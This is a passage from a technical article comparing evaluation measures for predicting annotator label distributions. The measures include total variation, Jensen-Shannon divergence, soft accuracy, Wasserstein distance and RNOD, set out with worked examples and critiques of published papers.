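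Neither measure needs a clipping constant, although code for JSD must count 0 × log 0 as zero, as it must for KL divergence. For the item on which annotators split 70/30 and all ten sampled answers gave the majority label, TV is 0.30 and JSD is 0.169 bits. The minority label, which the model never gave, contributes 0.15 to each, and the rest comes from the model's excess probability on the majority label. Clipping the zero at 10⁻⁷ would change JSD by about a millionth of a bit. Smoothing by adding one to each count has a larger effect, lowering TV to 0.22 and JSD to 0.057 bits. KL divergence varied much more, from 0.20 to 7.68 nats, depending on how the zero was treated.

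TV and JSD also remove the ranking's dependence on the clipping constant. Model A matched the annotators' 70/30 split on 19 items and gave the minority label zero probability on the twentieth, while model B predicted 30/70 every time. Model A does far better on both measures, with an average TV of 0.015 compared with 0.40 for model B, and an average JSD of 0.006 nats compared with 0.082.

Like KL divergence, JSD and TV take no account of the order of the labels.

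### Small and large errors

TV grows in proportion to the error, but JSD grows roughly with its square. To see why, let dᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ and suppose each difference is small compared with pᵢ. The midpoint is dᵢ/2 away from each distribution. Expanding the logarithms makes each of the two KL divergences about Σ (dᵢ/2)²/(2pᵢ), because the terms proportional to dᵢ cancel when summed over all labels. Their average is the same, so in nats

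JSD(p, q) ≈ Σ dᵢ² / (8pᵢ).

The same expansion gives Σ dᵢ²/(2pᵢ) for the usual KL divergence, which is four times the result for JSD. Because JSD is roughly quadratic in small errors, halving every error cuts it to about a quarter but only halves TV.

For an item on which annotators split 50/50, a prediction of 53/47 has a TV of 0.03 and a JSD of 0.00045 nats. A prediction of 80/20 has a TV of 0.30 and a JSD of 0.051 nats, so TV is ten times as large and JSD is more than a hundred times as large. The choice of measure therefore affects averages over a dataset. One model might be off by three percentage points on each of ten such items, while another is exact on nine and off by thirty points on the tenth. Their average TV is the same, but the second model's average JSD is about eleven times as high.

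JSD gives little weight to small errors, which can be useful because a gap of a few points may only reflect which annotators happened to take part. But when a model is already close to the annotators, the remaining differences produce JSD values that are hard to tell from zero.

Two predictions with the same TV can have different JSDs, depending on how the error is spread across the labels. Corander and colleagues prove bounds that, in the notation used here, put JSD in nats between TV²/2 and TV × ln 2. For a TV of 0.30, JSD can be anywhere from 0.045 to 0.208. The prediction of 80/20 for an even split is near the bottom of this range. A model that predicts 70%, 0% and 30% when the annotators' shares are 70%, 30% and 0% is at the top. In both cases 30% of the labels would have to change, but the second model puts the entire minority share on a label that no annotator chose, and its JSD is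 about four times as high.

### Soft accuracy

Some researchers prefer scores for which higher is better. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, propose *soft accuracy*, which adds up the smaller of the two shares for each label:

soft accuracy = Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ) = 1 − TV(p, q).

The equality holds because the smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their absolute difference. A dataset's soft accuracy is the average over its items. Kurniawan and colleagues took the idea from remote sensing, where a patch of a satellite image can contain both land and water. They interpret a soft accuracy of 70% to mean that the model predicts 70% of the annotators' distribution correctly. If the annotators are unanimous and the model puts all its probability on one label, soft accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. Other researchers had multiplied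 the two shares instead of taking the smaller one, but then a perfect prediction of a 50/50 split would score only 0.5.

Kurniawan and colleagues compare soft accuracy with 1 − JSD, an established score in which JSD is in bits. They prove that soft accuracy is never the higher of the two:

Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ) ≤ 1 − JSD(p, q).

Their proof uses a bound from Lin's paper, and the urns show why it holds. A coin flip decides whether a label comes from the annotators or the model, so there is one bit of uncertainty about the source. Seeing the label removes JSD bits on average and leaves 1 − JSD. If the label is i, the probability that it came from the annotators is tᵢ = pᵢ/(pᵢ + qᵢ), and the remaining uncertainty is the entropy of a split between tᵢ and 1 − tᵢ. This entropy is 0 when tᵢ is 0 or 1, and 1 bit when tᵢ is ½. The entropy curve is concave, so it is never below the straight lines that join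 these points, whose height is 2 min(tᵢ, 1 − tᵢ). Averaging this height over the labels, each weighted by its probability mᵢ, gives Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ), which is the soft accuracy. The average entropy, 1 − JSD, is therefore at least as high as the soft accuracy. The two are equal only if every label has either the same probability in both distributions or zero probability in one of them.

Soft accuracy and 1 − JSD can differ widely. When annotators split 50/50 and a model predicts 20/80, soft accuracy is 0.70 and 1 − JSD is about 0.93. Kurniawan and colleagues consider the higher number potentially misleading because it is so close to a perfect score. The parachute item is an even clearer case. When annotators split evenly between two answers, a model that is 100% certain of one has a soft accuracy of 0.50 but a 1 − JSD of 0.69.

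This problem affects how the score is interpreted, not how models rank on these items. For a two-label item with an even split, both scores put all possible predictions in the same order. Kurniawan and colleagues recommend reporting both and relying on soft accuracy when the number has to be easy to interpret.

Soft accuracy can mislead too, particularly when one label is rare. Suppose that on average 5% of annotators call a comment hateful, and a model gives "hateful" a probability of zero for every comment. Its soft accuracy is 0.95. For such cases Kurniawan and colleagues propose *soft macro F1*, which calculates a separate score for each label k over all items i and then averages over the labels. The score for one label is

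2 Σᵢ min(pᵢₖ, qᵢₖ) / Σᵢ (pᵢₖ + qᵢₖ).

The model in this example gets 0 for "hateful" and 0.97 for the other label, so its soft macro F1 is 0.49.

In some tasks annotators can choose several labels for an item, so the labels' shares can add up to more than 1. For these tasks, Kurniawan and colleagues use *soft micro F1*, which has the same formula but sums over labels as well as items. If 80% of annotators chose one label and 60% another, and a model predicts 60% for both, the score is 2 × 1.2 / 2.6, or about 0.92. When every distribution sums to 1, the formula reduces to soft accuracy.

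A model doesn't have to be trained on the measure used to score it. Kurniawan and colleagues trained some models directly on JSD, soft accuracy or soft micro F1, and others with ordinary cross-entropy, either on soft labels or on each annotator's label separately. The cross-entropy methods did at least as well in 23 of 26 comparisons, even though each comparison used the measure that the other model had trained on. On a hate speech dataset where one label was much more common than the other, training directly on soft accuracy failed, and the model gave the same output for every item.

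### Reporting conventions

Papers use several versions of these measures, sometimes under the same name. The table shows each version's value when annotators split 50/50 and a model predicts 100/0.

| Version | Value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, nats | 0.216 | 0.693 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, bits | 0.311 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, natural logarithm | 0.465 | 0.833 |
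| Jensen-Shannon distance, base-2 logarithm | 0.558 | 1 |
| Total variation distance | 0.500 | 1 |
| Manhattan distance | 1.000 | 2 |

The *Jensen-Shannon distance* is the square root of the divergence. Mathematicians have good reason to prefer it because, unlike the divergence, it satisfies the triangle inequality, which requires that going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. In bits, the divergence is 0.311 between 100/0 and 50/50 and also between 50/50 and 0/100, for a total of 0.623, but it is 1 between 100/0 and 0/100. The corresponding distances are 0.558, 0.558 and 1, which satisfy the inequality. TV also satisfies it.

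For scoring a model against annotators, the square root's effect on averages matters more. Suppose one model's divergences on two items are 0 and 0.09, and another model's are 0.04 and 0.04. The second model is better by average divergence (0.040 against 0.045), but the first is better by average distance (0.15 against 0.20). Taking the root also gives small errors more relative weight, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the error, while the distance grows roughly in proportion to it. For an even split, a prediction of 53/47 has a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.021 in natural logarithms. A prediction of 80/20, which has ten times the error, has a distance about ten times as large, at 0.225.

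Dividing nats by 0.693 gives bits, and halving the Manhattan distance gives TV. Both conversions also work for averages, and neither can change a ranking. Readers still have to know which version a paper uses, and they can't rely on the name. Corander and colleagues call the full sum of absolute differences the total variation distance, so their maximum is 2, while Rizzi and colleagues call the same sum the Manhattan distance.

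Nie and colleagues use the abbreviation JSD for the Jensen-Shannon distance and give its range as 0 to 1, which is only correct for base-2 logarithms. They don't state the base, but their results suggest they used natural logarithms. With three labels, the KL divergence of their uniform baseline, which gives every label the same probability, should be log 3 minus the annotators' average entropy. On one part of their data, they report an average entropy of 0.80 and a KL divergence of 0.5457, which are consistent only if the entropy is in bits and the KL divergence is in nats (1.099 − 0.554 = 0.545). On the two-label part, the baseline's Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.3205, whereas base-2 logarithms would have given at least 0.327. The highest possible distance in their results therefore appears to be 0.833, not 1.

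Rizzi and colleagues define JSD without the square root but report its square root in their examples. For the 90/10 item, they report 0.1897 for a prediction of 100/0 and 0.1801 for 70/30, while their formula gives 0.036 and 0.032. They also say the measure satisfies the triangle inequality, which is true of the square root but not of their formula.

Software may be part of the reason. The "jensenshannon" function in the Python library SciPy returns the square root of the divergence and uses natural logarithms by default. According to a user's report on GitHub, another package returns the divergence itself under the name "distance". Two researchers using different Jensen-Shannon functions on the same predictions can therefore get 0.465 and 0.216.

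Even a single paper can report Jensen-Shannon divergence in several forms. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the probabilities of choosing different airports, restaurants and products. They report most divergences in nats, one set in bits to match a column of entropies, and others as square roots, which are distances. They state this clearly and warn against comparing divergences with distances. The divergence between two ways of getting a distribution from the same model is 0.64 bits, or 0.44 nats, which is within the range of 0.36 to 0.50 nats between three sizes of Llama model. A reader who missed the change of units could easily compare 0.64 with that range and wrongly conclude that the method of asking matters more than the choice of model.

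Huang and colleagues also converted distances to divergences correctly, by squaring each airport's distance before averaging. They did this to compare the effect of the season with other effects, and got a mean divergence of 0.098. Squaring the average distance would have given a lower number unless all the distances were equal, so a reader can't recover the mean divergence from the average distance alone. A paper can avoid most of this confusion by printing its formula, including the base of the logarithm, and the score for a simple case such as 100/0 against 50/50.

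## Wasserstein distance for ordered labels

KL divergence, JSD and TV compare two distributions label by label, so they ignore how far apart the labels are on a scale. Sakai gives an example with five sentiment labels in *A Closer Look at Evaluation Measures for Ordinal Quantification*. Suppose every tweet about a topic is highly positive. One model labels them all positive, one step off, and another labels them all highly negative, four steps off. Both models get the worst possible TV (1) and JSD (1 bit), and KL divergence is infinite for both.

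Wasserstein distance (W1) is the least total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, where each movement counts as the share of probability moved times the number of steps. It is 1 for the first model and 4 for the second. In the sarcasm item, a quarter of annotators chose rating 3. If a model's prediction matches the annotator distribution except that it puts that quarter on rating 4, W1 is 0.25. If it puts that quarter on rating 6, W1 is 0.75. TV is 0.25 in both cases. Researchers also call W1 the *earth mover's distance* or the *match distance*.

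### The cumulative formula

There is no need to search for the cheapest way of moving the probability. Let Pₖ be the share of annotators who chose label k or a lower one, and Qₖ the model's probability for the same labels. If these differ, at least |Pₖ − Qₖ| has to cross the boundary between labels k and k + 1, whatever else moves. Each crossing is one step, so W1 can't be lower than the sum of these differences over all the boundaries. Matching the two distributions in order, starting from the lowest label, achieves this minimum because it never moves probability both ways across the same boundary. For K labels, therefore,

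W1(p, q) = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, with k running from 1 to K − 1.

Here is an example with a five-point scale.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Annotators, cumulative | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Model, cumulative | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Absolute difference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The differences add up to 0.7. Multiplying each amount of probability moved by the distance it moves gives the same total. Turning the annotators' distribution into the model's requires moving 0.1 from rating 1 to rating 4, which adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and another 0.1 from rating 1 to rating 5, which adds 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

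In this example, TV is 0.2, the amount of probability that has to move. Dividing W1 by TV gives 3.5, the average number of steps that this probability moves. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which compares language models with survey answers, describes TV as a Wasserstein distance in which every move counts as one step, however far it goes. W1 is therefore at least TV and at most K − 1 times TV.

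Two labels have only one boundary, where the cumulative share is the share of the first label. W1 is then |p₁ − q₁|, which equals TV, or half the Manhattan distance. Reporting both W1 and TV for toxic/not toxic labels is therefore redundant.

### Empty categories and overconfidence

W1 needs no clipping constant either. Unlike the other measures, it depends on which empty categories receive probability. The overconfident model for the sarcasm item, with 0.90 on rating 1 and 0.02 on each of the others, has a W1 of 0.69. Moving all of the 0.06 it put on ratings 4, 5 and 6 to rating 6 raises W1 to 0.75 but leaves KL divergence unchanged.

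W1 can penalize overconfidence only lightly. Suppose the annotators' shares for ratings 1 to 5 are 0, 0.05, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.25. One model puts all its probability on rating 4, and another spreads its probability evenly over all five ratings.

| Prediction | W1 | TV | JSD, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of 4 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.216 |
| Even over 1 to 5 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.128 |

The even prediction is closer to the annotator distribution under TV and JSD, but the certain one is closer under W1. Almost all the annotators chose 4 or a rating next to it, so the certain model's probability only has to move a short distance. The even model puts 40% of its probability on ratings 1 and 2, which only 5% of the annotators chose.

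Sakai found the same pattern on real data. In two competitions run by NTCIR, a Japanese evaluation forum, 19 or 20 assessors rated each conversation between a customer and a helpdesk on five-point scales. Sakai compared a single-rating baseline, which put all its probability on the assessors' most common rating, taken from the reference itself, with a uniform baseline, which spread its probability evenly. Across 2,070 comparisons, each for one scale and one conversation, the single-rating baseline was better under W1 in 1,141 and the uniform baseline in 845. Under JSD, the single-rating baseline was better in only 555 and the uniform baseline in 1,515. The results for TV were similar, at 654 and 1,353. On some datasets, the difference between the baselines was statistically significant under both W1 and JSD, but in opposite directions.

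Sakai finds W1's ranking generally intuitive, because the certain baseline uses the correct answers while the even baseline contains no information. This argument is fair if the aim is to predict roughly where the ratings lie. But the certain baseline predicts no disagreement on any conversation, so a good W1 score alone is not evidence that a model has captured how much people disagree.

### Polarised items

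Suppose half the annotators choose 1 and half choose 5. The table compares four predictions for this item.

| Prediction | W1 | TV | JSD, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on 2, half on 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Certain of 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Certain of 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Even over 1 to 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

The model that split its probability between 2 and 4 correctly predicted two opposing camps but placed each one step too close to the middle. TV and JSD give it the worst possible score, the same as a model that is certain of 3. W1 gives it a distance of 1.0, half that of the certain model. A moderator would learn much more from the split prediction, which is a good reason to use W1 for ordered labels.

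W1 does worse at distinguishing between the two certain predictions. A certain 3 matches no annotator's label and a certain 1 matches half of them, but both score 2.0, as does any other certain prediction. This is the worst possible score for this item, because the annotators' cumulative share is 0.5 at all four boundaries and no prediction can be off by more than 0.5 at any of them.

Whether the two certain predictions deserve the same score depends on how the prediction will be used. If the ratings will be averaged, a certain 3 is better because it matches the annotators' mean, while a certain 1 misses it by two points. If the prediction should represent the annotators' actual answers, a certain 1 is better, and both TV and JSD rank it that way. Reporting TV alongside W1 would show the difference between the two predictions.

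The same thing happens with real annotations. The paraphrase item about aliens had ratings of −3, −1, 4 and 5 on the scale from −5 to 5. A prediction that puts all its probability on any one rating from −1 to 4 gets a W1 of 3.25, even if nobody chose that rating, as with 0, 1, 2 and 3. A uniform prediction over all eleven ratings gets 1.34. W1 penalises overconfidence heavily on items like this, but it can reward certainty when the ratings cluster around one point.

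*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), which proposes W1 as one of several training objectives for rating scales, raises the further concern that W1 doesn't directly constrain the mean rating. It does limit the error in the mean, because the difference between the two means, |Σ (Pₖ − Qₖ)|, can't be larger than W1. A W1 of 0.1 therefore guarantees that the means are within 0.1 of each other. A larger W1 allows a larger difference but doesn't imply one. The model that split its probability between 2 and 4 has a W1 of 1.0 and the correct mean, while a model that predicts 4 when everyone chose 3 has the same W1 but a mean that is one point too high.

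### Spacing of the scale points

The cumulative formula counts every boundary as one step, so it assumes that the labels are equally far apart. Bunse, Moreo and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification*, make this explicit by giving each boundary its own distance dₖ:

Σ dₖ |Pₖ − Qₖ|.

They then set every dₖ to 1. This choice can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model is off by 0.2 at the boundary between 1 and 2, and another is off by 0.3 at the boundary between 4 and 5. With equal spacing, the first model is better because its score is 0.2 and the second model's is 0.3. If the step from 1 to 2 counts double, the first model's score becomes 0.4 and the second model is better.

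Equal spacing is hard to defend for some scales. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels of medical urgency: monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. There is no obvious reason to treat the three steps between them as equally serious. *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (2020) criticizes mean absolute error for assuming fixed distances between classes. The criticism also applies to W1, because W1 equals the absolute error when the annotators are unanimous and the model is certain.

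By contrast, Sakai (2021), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measures for Ordinal Classification and Ordinal Quantification*, lists W1 as a measure that doesn't assume equal spacing, perhaps because the usual formula contains no explicit distances. But leaving out dₖ has the same effect as setting every dₖ to 1, so Bunse and colleagues describe the assumption more accurately.

### Normalisation

The highest possible W1 on a K-point scale is K − 1. It is 5 for the six-point sarcasm scale and 10 for the eleven-point paraphrase scale, the two scales on which Leonardelli and colleagues used W1. Many researchers divide W1 by K − 1 to get a score between 0 and 1. Bunse and colleagues do this because raw scores tend to rise with the number of labels, which makes datasets with different scales hard to compare.

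Dividing by K − 1 doesn't make scores fully comparable. An error of one step becomes 0.2 on the sarcasm scale and 0.1 on the paraphrase scale, which is only right if a step on the longer scale matters half as much. The worst possible score also varies between items. A model gets this score by putting all the probability on the end of the scale further from the annotators' mean. On a five-point scale, the worst normalised score is 1 if every annotator chose 1, but only 0.5 if they all chose 3 or split evenly between 1 and 5. A normalised W1 of 0.5 can therefore be a moderate error on one item and the worst possible on another.

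Dividing each item's W1 by the largest possible value for that item would put every item on the same range, but the same error would then count for more on items with a mean near the middle of the scale.

### Squared differences

A close relative of W1 squares the differences between the cumulative shares before adding them up:

Σ (Pₖ − Qₖ)².

The *Cramér distance* is the sum of the squared gaps between the two cumulative distributions at each boundary between adjacent ratings, though some definitions take the square root. W1 sums the absolute gaps, so the Cramér distance gives relatively more weight to one large gap than to several small ones. Suppose the annotators' shares for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Model A moves 0.1 from rating 1 to rating 5, which creates a gap of 0.1 at each of the four boundaries. Model B moves 0.3 from rating 3 to rating 4, which creates a single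 gap of 0.3. B is closer to the annotators by W1 (0.3 against 0.4 for A), but A is closer by the Cramér distance without the square root (0.04 against 0.09 for B).

The *ranked probability score* applies the same idea to one annotator's label y. It compares Qₖ with 1 if y is at most k and with 0 otherwise, squares the differences and adds them up. Averaging this score over an item's annotators gives

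Σ (Pₖ − Qₖ)² + Σ Pₖ(1 − Pₖ).

The second sum depends only on the annotators' labels, so the average ranked probability score and the squared distance rank models in the same order, just as cross-entropy and KL divergence do.

Like cross-entropy, the ranked probability score is a proper score, but W1 is not when the reference is a single label. Suppose 70% of people would choose label 1 and 30% label 2, and a researcher scores each prediction against one randomly chosen person's label. The expected W1 is 0.30 for a prediction of 100/0 and 0.42 for the correct 70/30, so W1 rewards overconfidence. The expected ranked probability score is 0.30 for 100/0 and 0.21 for 70/30. The problem shrinks as the number of annotators grows, because the reference gets closer to the true distribution.

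Squaring doesn't help with polarised items. When annotators split evenly between 1 and 5, the squared distance is 0.5 for a prediction split evenly between 2 and 4, and 1.0 for any prediction that puts all its probability on one label.

### Tests on competition entries

Sakai tested how much the choice of measure matters by rescoring entries from earlier competitions. The main data came from an NTCIR competition in which 22 systems predicted ratings of 300 helpdesk conversations for task accomplishment, dialogue effectiveness and customer satisfaction. For each kind of rating, Sakai ranked the systems with W1 (divided by K − 1), JSD, TV and three other measures. The table shows the agreement between rankings as Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

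| Rating | JSD and TV | JSD and W1 | TV and W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task accomplishment | 0.931 | 0.714 | 0.680 |
| Dialogue effectiveness | 0.948 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Customer satisfaction | 0.965 | 0.619 | 0.584 |

The 22 systems form 231 pairs. For customer satisfaction, JSD and TV order only 4 of these pairs differently (τ = 0.965), while JSD and W1 order 44 differently (τ = 0.619). The JSD and W1 rankings were closer on two sets of tweets about various topics, where τ was about 0.91. Sakai considers those results less reliable because they come from fewer systems and test cases.

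Sakai also checked whether each measure gives a stable ranking by splitting the conversations in half at random 1,000 times and comparing the rankings from the two halves. The average τ for W1 was 0.865 for dialogue effectiveness, the best of the six measures, but 0.717 for task accomplishment and 0.745 for customer satisfaction, both the worst of the six. The average τ for JSD ranged only from 0.842 to 0.901. W1 also gave fewer statistically significant differences between systems. For task accomplishment, 84 of the 231 pairs differed significantly under W1, compared with 135 under JSD and 138 under TV.

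These results led Sakai to recommend a different measure first and W1 second. The preferred one is *root normalised order-aware divergence* (RNOD). For each label i that annotators chose, it adds up the squared errors on all the labels j, weighted by their distance from i:

Σⱼ |i − j| (qⱼ − pⱼ)².

RNOD averages these sums over the chosen labels, divides by K − 1 and takes the square root. *On Variants of Root Normalised Order-aware Divergence* (Sakai, 2022) compared measures on eight datasets, and RNOD was again the most stable overall of those for ordered labels. A variant that replaced equal spacing with distances based on the annotators' shares was no more stable.

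RNOD is harder to justify if the measure should reflect the order of the labels. It ranked systems almost the same way as JSD, which ignores order, with a τ of 0.939, 0.991 and 0.948 for the three kinds of rating. At 0.991, the two measures disagreed on one pair of systems out of 231. On the item split between 1 and 5, RNOD is 0.50 for a certain 1, 0.71 for the prediction split between 2 and 4, and 0.87 for a certain 3. It therefore separates the two certain predictions, which W1 can't, but it also gives a better score to a model that ignores half the annotators than to one that places both groups one step off.

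Stability and significant differences are useful, but they can't show that a measure ranks systems correctly. Sakai makes this point about significance, and none of these tests compared the rankings with people's judgements of which predictions were better.

### Spacing taken from the data

Benito-Santos and Ghajari (2025), in *Beyond Averages*, replaced equal spacing with distances calculated from the ratings themselves. Their dataset, Soft-STS-15, contains 7,890 pairs of English sentences that crowd workers rated for similarity from 0 to 5. If nₖ is the number of times that annotators gave rating k in the data, the distance between ratings i and j is

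dᵢⱼ = (nᵢ + … + nⱼ − (nᵢ + nⱼ)/2)².

After rescaling so that no distance exceeds 1, neighbouring ratings are about 0.03 apart, except for 0 and 1, which are 0.10 apart. The formula makes that step longer because 0 is a very common rating, and the most common one for about a third of the pairs. The distances depend on how often annotators used each rating, not on how different the ratings seemed to them, although Benito-Santos and Ghajari call them perceptual distances. A dataset with fewer unrelated sentence pairs would have a shorter step from 0 to 1, even if the labels meant the same thing.

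Their score squares the distances, so it is not W1 with different spacing, and the cumulative formula doesn't apply. That formula only works if a long move counts the same as the short steps that make it up. On an evenly spaced scale, moving probability four steps at once adds 16 times the amount moved to the total, while moving it in four separate steps adds 4 times. Moving 0.1 from rating 1 to rating 5 adds 1.6 if all the annotators chose 1 or 5. If ratings 2, 3 and 4 each have a share of at least 0.1, it adds only 0.4, because 0.1 can move up one step from each of the ratings 1 to 4. W1 is 0.4 in both cases.

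Benito-Santos and Ghajari used this score to compare models trained in different ways. One learned the average rating for each pair, and they turned its predictions into distributions by placing a bell-shaped curve around the predicted average. Another learned from the individual ratings and predicted a probability for each label. The average distance from the annotators' distributions was 0.0311 for the model trained on averages and 0.0342 for the one trained on individual ratings. Temperature scaling lowered the second distance to 0.0296, the best result in the study.

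This advantage came from the pairs with more annotator agreement. On the third with the least agreement, the scaled model scored 0.0486 and the model trained on averages scored 0.0481. This is surprising because a bell-shaped curve has only one peak and can't represent two opposing groups of annotators. Either few of the contested pairs were polarised or the score penalised the missing second peak too little to matter, but the published averages are not enough to tell which.

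The results may also be better than either model would achieve in use. Benito-Santos and Ghajari grouped the pairs by the annotators' most common rating and level of agreement, then fitted the temperature and the width of the curve separately for each group. As they acknowledge, the ratings needed for this grouping don't exist for a pair that nobody has annotated.

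## Constructed examples in which the scores disagree

Suppose ten annotators rate a comment from 1 to 5. Nobody chooses 1, one annotator chooses 2, two choose 3, four choose 4 and three choose 5. Here are this reference distribution and four invented predictions of it.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Prediction A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
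| Prediction B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Prediction C | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Prediction D | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

A is overconfident, giving the most common rating twice the annotators' share. B is uniform and contains no information about the comment. C is within five percentage points of the annotators on four ratings but gives rating 2 a probability of zero. D matches the annotators on ratings 2, 3 and 4 but moves 0.20 of the probability from rating 5 to rating 1, the opposite end of the scale.

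| Prediction | KL divergence, clipped at 10⁻¹² | JSD, nats | TV | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.423 | 0.094 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.330 | 0.100 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| C | 2.440 | 0.037 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.330 | 0.095 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus the entropy of the reference. That entropy is 1.280 for all four predictions, so both measures rank them in the same order.

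C is the best prediction under JSD, TV and W1 but by far the worst under KL divergence. The rating it omitted adds 0.1 × ln(0.1/10⁻¹²) = 2.533 to the KL divergence, and its slight overstatement of the other three chosen ratings subtracts only 0.093. The same omission accounts for all of C's TV score of 0.10, because one annotator in ten chose that rating. Reversing the direction of KL divergence makes C the best prediction. Nobody chose rating 1, but A, B and D all gave it some probability, so KL(q‖p) is infinite for them and 0.108 for C.

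A ranks last under TV and second under W1. Matching the annotators' distribution requires moving 41% of A's probability, compared with 20% of D's. But that 41% moves only 1.2 steps on average, while D's 20% moves four steps.

A also scores better than D under JSD, which does not account for the distance between ratings. D assigns a probability of 0.20 to a rating that no annotator chose, and this alone adds 0.069 to its JSD. A's errors are larger in total, but nearly all of them are on ratings that annotators chose. The two JSD scores differ by only 0.001, so a small change to either prediction could reverse their order.

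B and D tie exactly under KL divergence, at 0.3 × ln 3. D's whole score comes from rating 5, which it understates by a factor of three. B understates ratings 4 and 5 by smaller factors, and overstating rating 2 lowers its total. D does better on all the other scores, which seems right given that it has three of the five ratings exactly correct and B has one.

B also scores better than A under KL divergence and TV. The order reverses under W1, as it did for the certain and even predictions on other rating scales, because A's probability has a shorter distance to move to match the annotators' distribution.

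### C's rank and the clipping constant

The KL divergence of C depends on the constant that replaces its zero. The other predictions all assign a probability of at least 0.02 to every rating that annotators chose, so their scores are the same for every constant in this table.

| Clipping constant | KL divergence of C | Rank of C |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 2.440 | last |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.289 | last |
| 10⁻³ | 0.368 | third, ahead of A |
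| 10⁻² | 0.138 | first |

C ranks first when the clipping constant exceeds about 0.0015. These figures use the clipped probabilities without renormalising them. Renormalising after clipping at 10⁻² would raise C's score to 0.157, which is still the best of the four.

C's last place also depends on a single annotator. If the only person who chose rating 2 had chosen 3, C's KL divergence would be 0.007 and C would rank first with any of these constants.

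### Requirements for a score

Rizzi and colleagues tried to decide between scores by listing the properties a good one should have. They checked cross-entropy, JSD, Manhattan distance (twice TV) and *Euclidean distance*, which is the square root of the summed squared differences:

√Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

They left out Wasserstein distance because it adds no information beyond Manhattan distance with only two labels. The table gives their verdicts for two-label items. Manhattan and Euclidean distance share a column because they received the same verdicts.

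| Requirement | Cross-entropy | JSD | Manhattan and Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry: swapping reference and prediction doesn't change the score | fails | passes | passes |
| Boundedness: the score has a lower and an upper limit | passes | passes | passes |
| Triangle inequality: going through a third distribution is never shorter | fails | passes | passes |
| Transitivity: if q is closer to p than r is, q is also closer to r than p is | fails | fails | passes |
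| Sum invariance: adding the same amount to both probabilities never raises the score | fails | fails | passes |
| Best score at a perfect match | passes | passes | passes |
| Fair penalty: a smaller error always gets a better score | fails | fails | passes |
| All perfect matches get the same score | fails | passes | passes |
| Scale sensitivity: multiplying both by c multiplies the score by at most a power of c | fails | passes | passes |

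Manhattan and Euclidean distance pass every test, so Rizzi and colleagues recommend them for two-label tasks. Leonardelli and colleagues cite this argument as the reason for replacing cross-entropy in the 2025 competition. But closer examination doesn't support several of the marks.

KL divergence would pass two of the tests that cross-entropy fails, those for perfect matches and scale. The algebra that Rizzi and colleagues use for JSD also works for KL divergence on the scale test, since multiplying p and q by c leaves their ratio unchanged and multiplies the sum by c. KL divergence and cross-entropy rank models identically on a fixed set of items, so neither failure can cause cross-entropy to rank the wrong model first.

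Cross-entropy passes the boundedness test only because of clipping, as Rizzi and colleagues partly acknowledge. Their example for the triangle inequality also depends on clipping. Annotators split 70/30, one model predicts 95/5 and another predicts 100/0. With clipping at 10⁻¹², the cross-entropy from the annotators directly to the 100/0 prediction is 8.2893, but the two steps through the 95/5 prediction add up to only 2.3162. Without clipping, both routes would be infinite and the example would show no violation. Cross-entropy does violate the triangle inequality even without clipping. If the second model predicts 99.9/0.1 instead of 100/0, the direct route is 2.073 and the indirect route is 1.281.

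The square root of JSD, which the paper's examples report, satisfies the triangle inequality, though JSD itself does not. Taking the root doesn't change the conclusion about whether the penalties are fair, because it preserves the order of any two scores.

No score can satisfy transitivity, symmetry and the fair penalty together. Suppose annotators split 50/50, one model predicts 60/40 and another predicts 30/70. The 60/40 model is closer to the annotators, so transitivity requires it to be closer to the 30/70 model than the annotators are. But the two models are 30 points apart, while the annotators are only 20 points from the 30/70 model, so symmetry and the fair penalty together require the opposite. Manhattan and Euclidean distance should have failed transitivity, as the example that Rizzi and colleagues use against JSD shows. The reference there is 90/10, and the predictions of 100/0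 and 70/30 are at Manhattan distances of 0.2 and 0.4 from it. Transitivity requires the two predictions to be less than 0.4 apart, but they are 0.6 apart.

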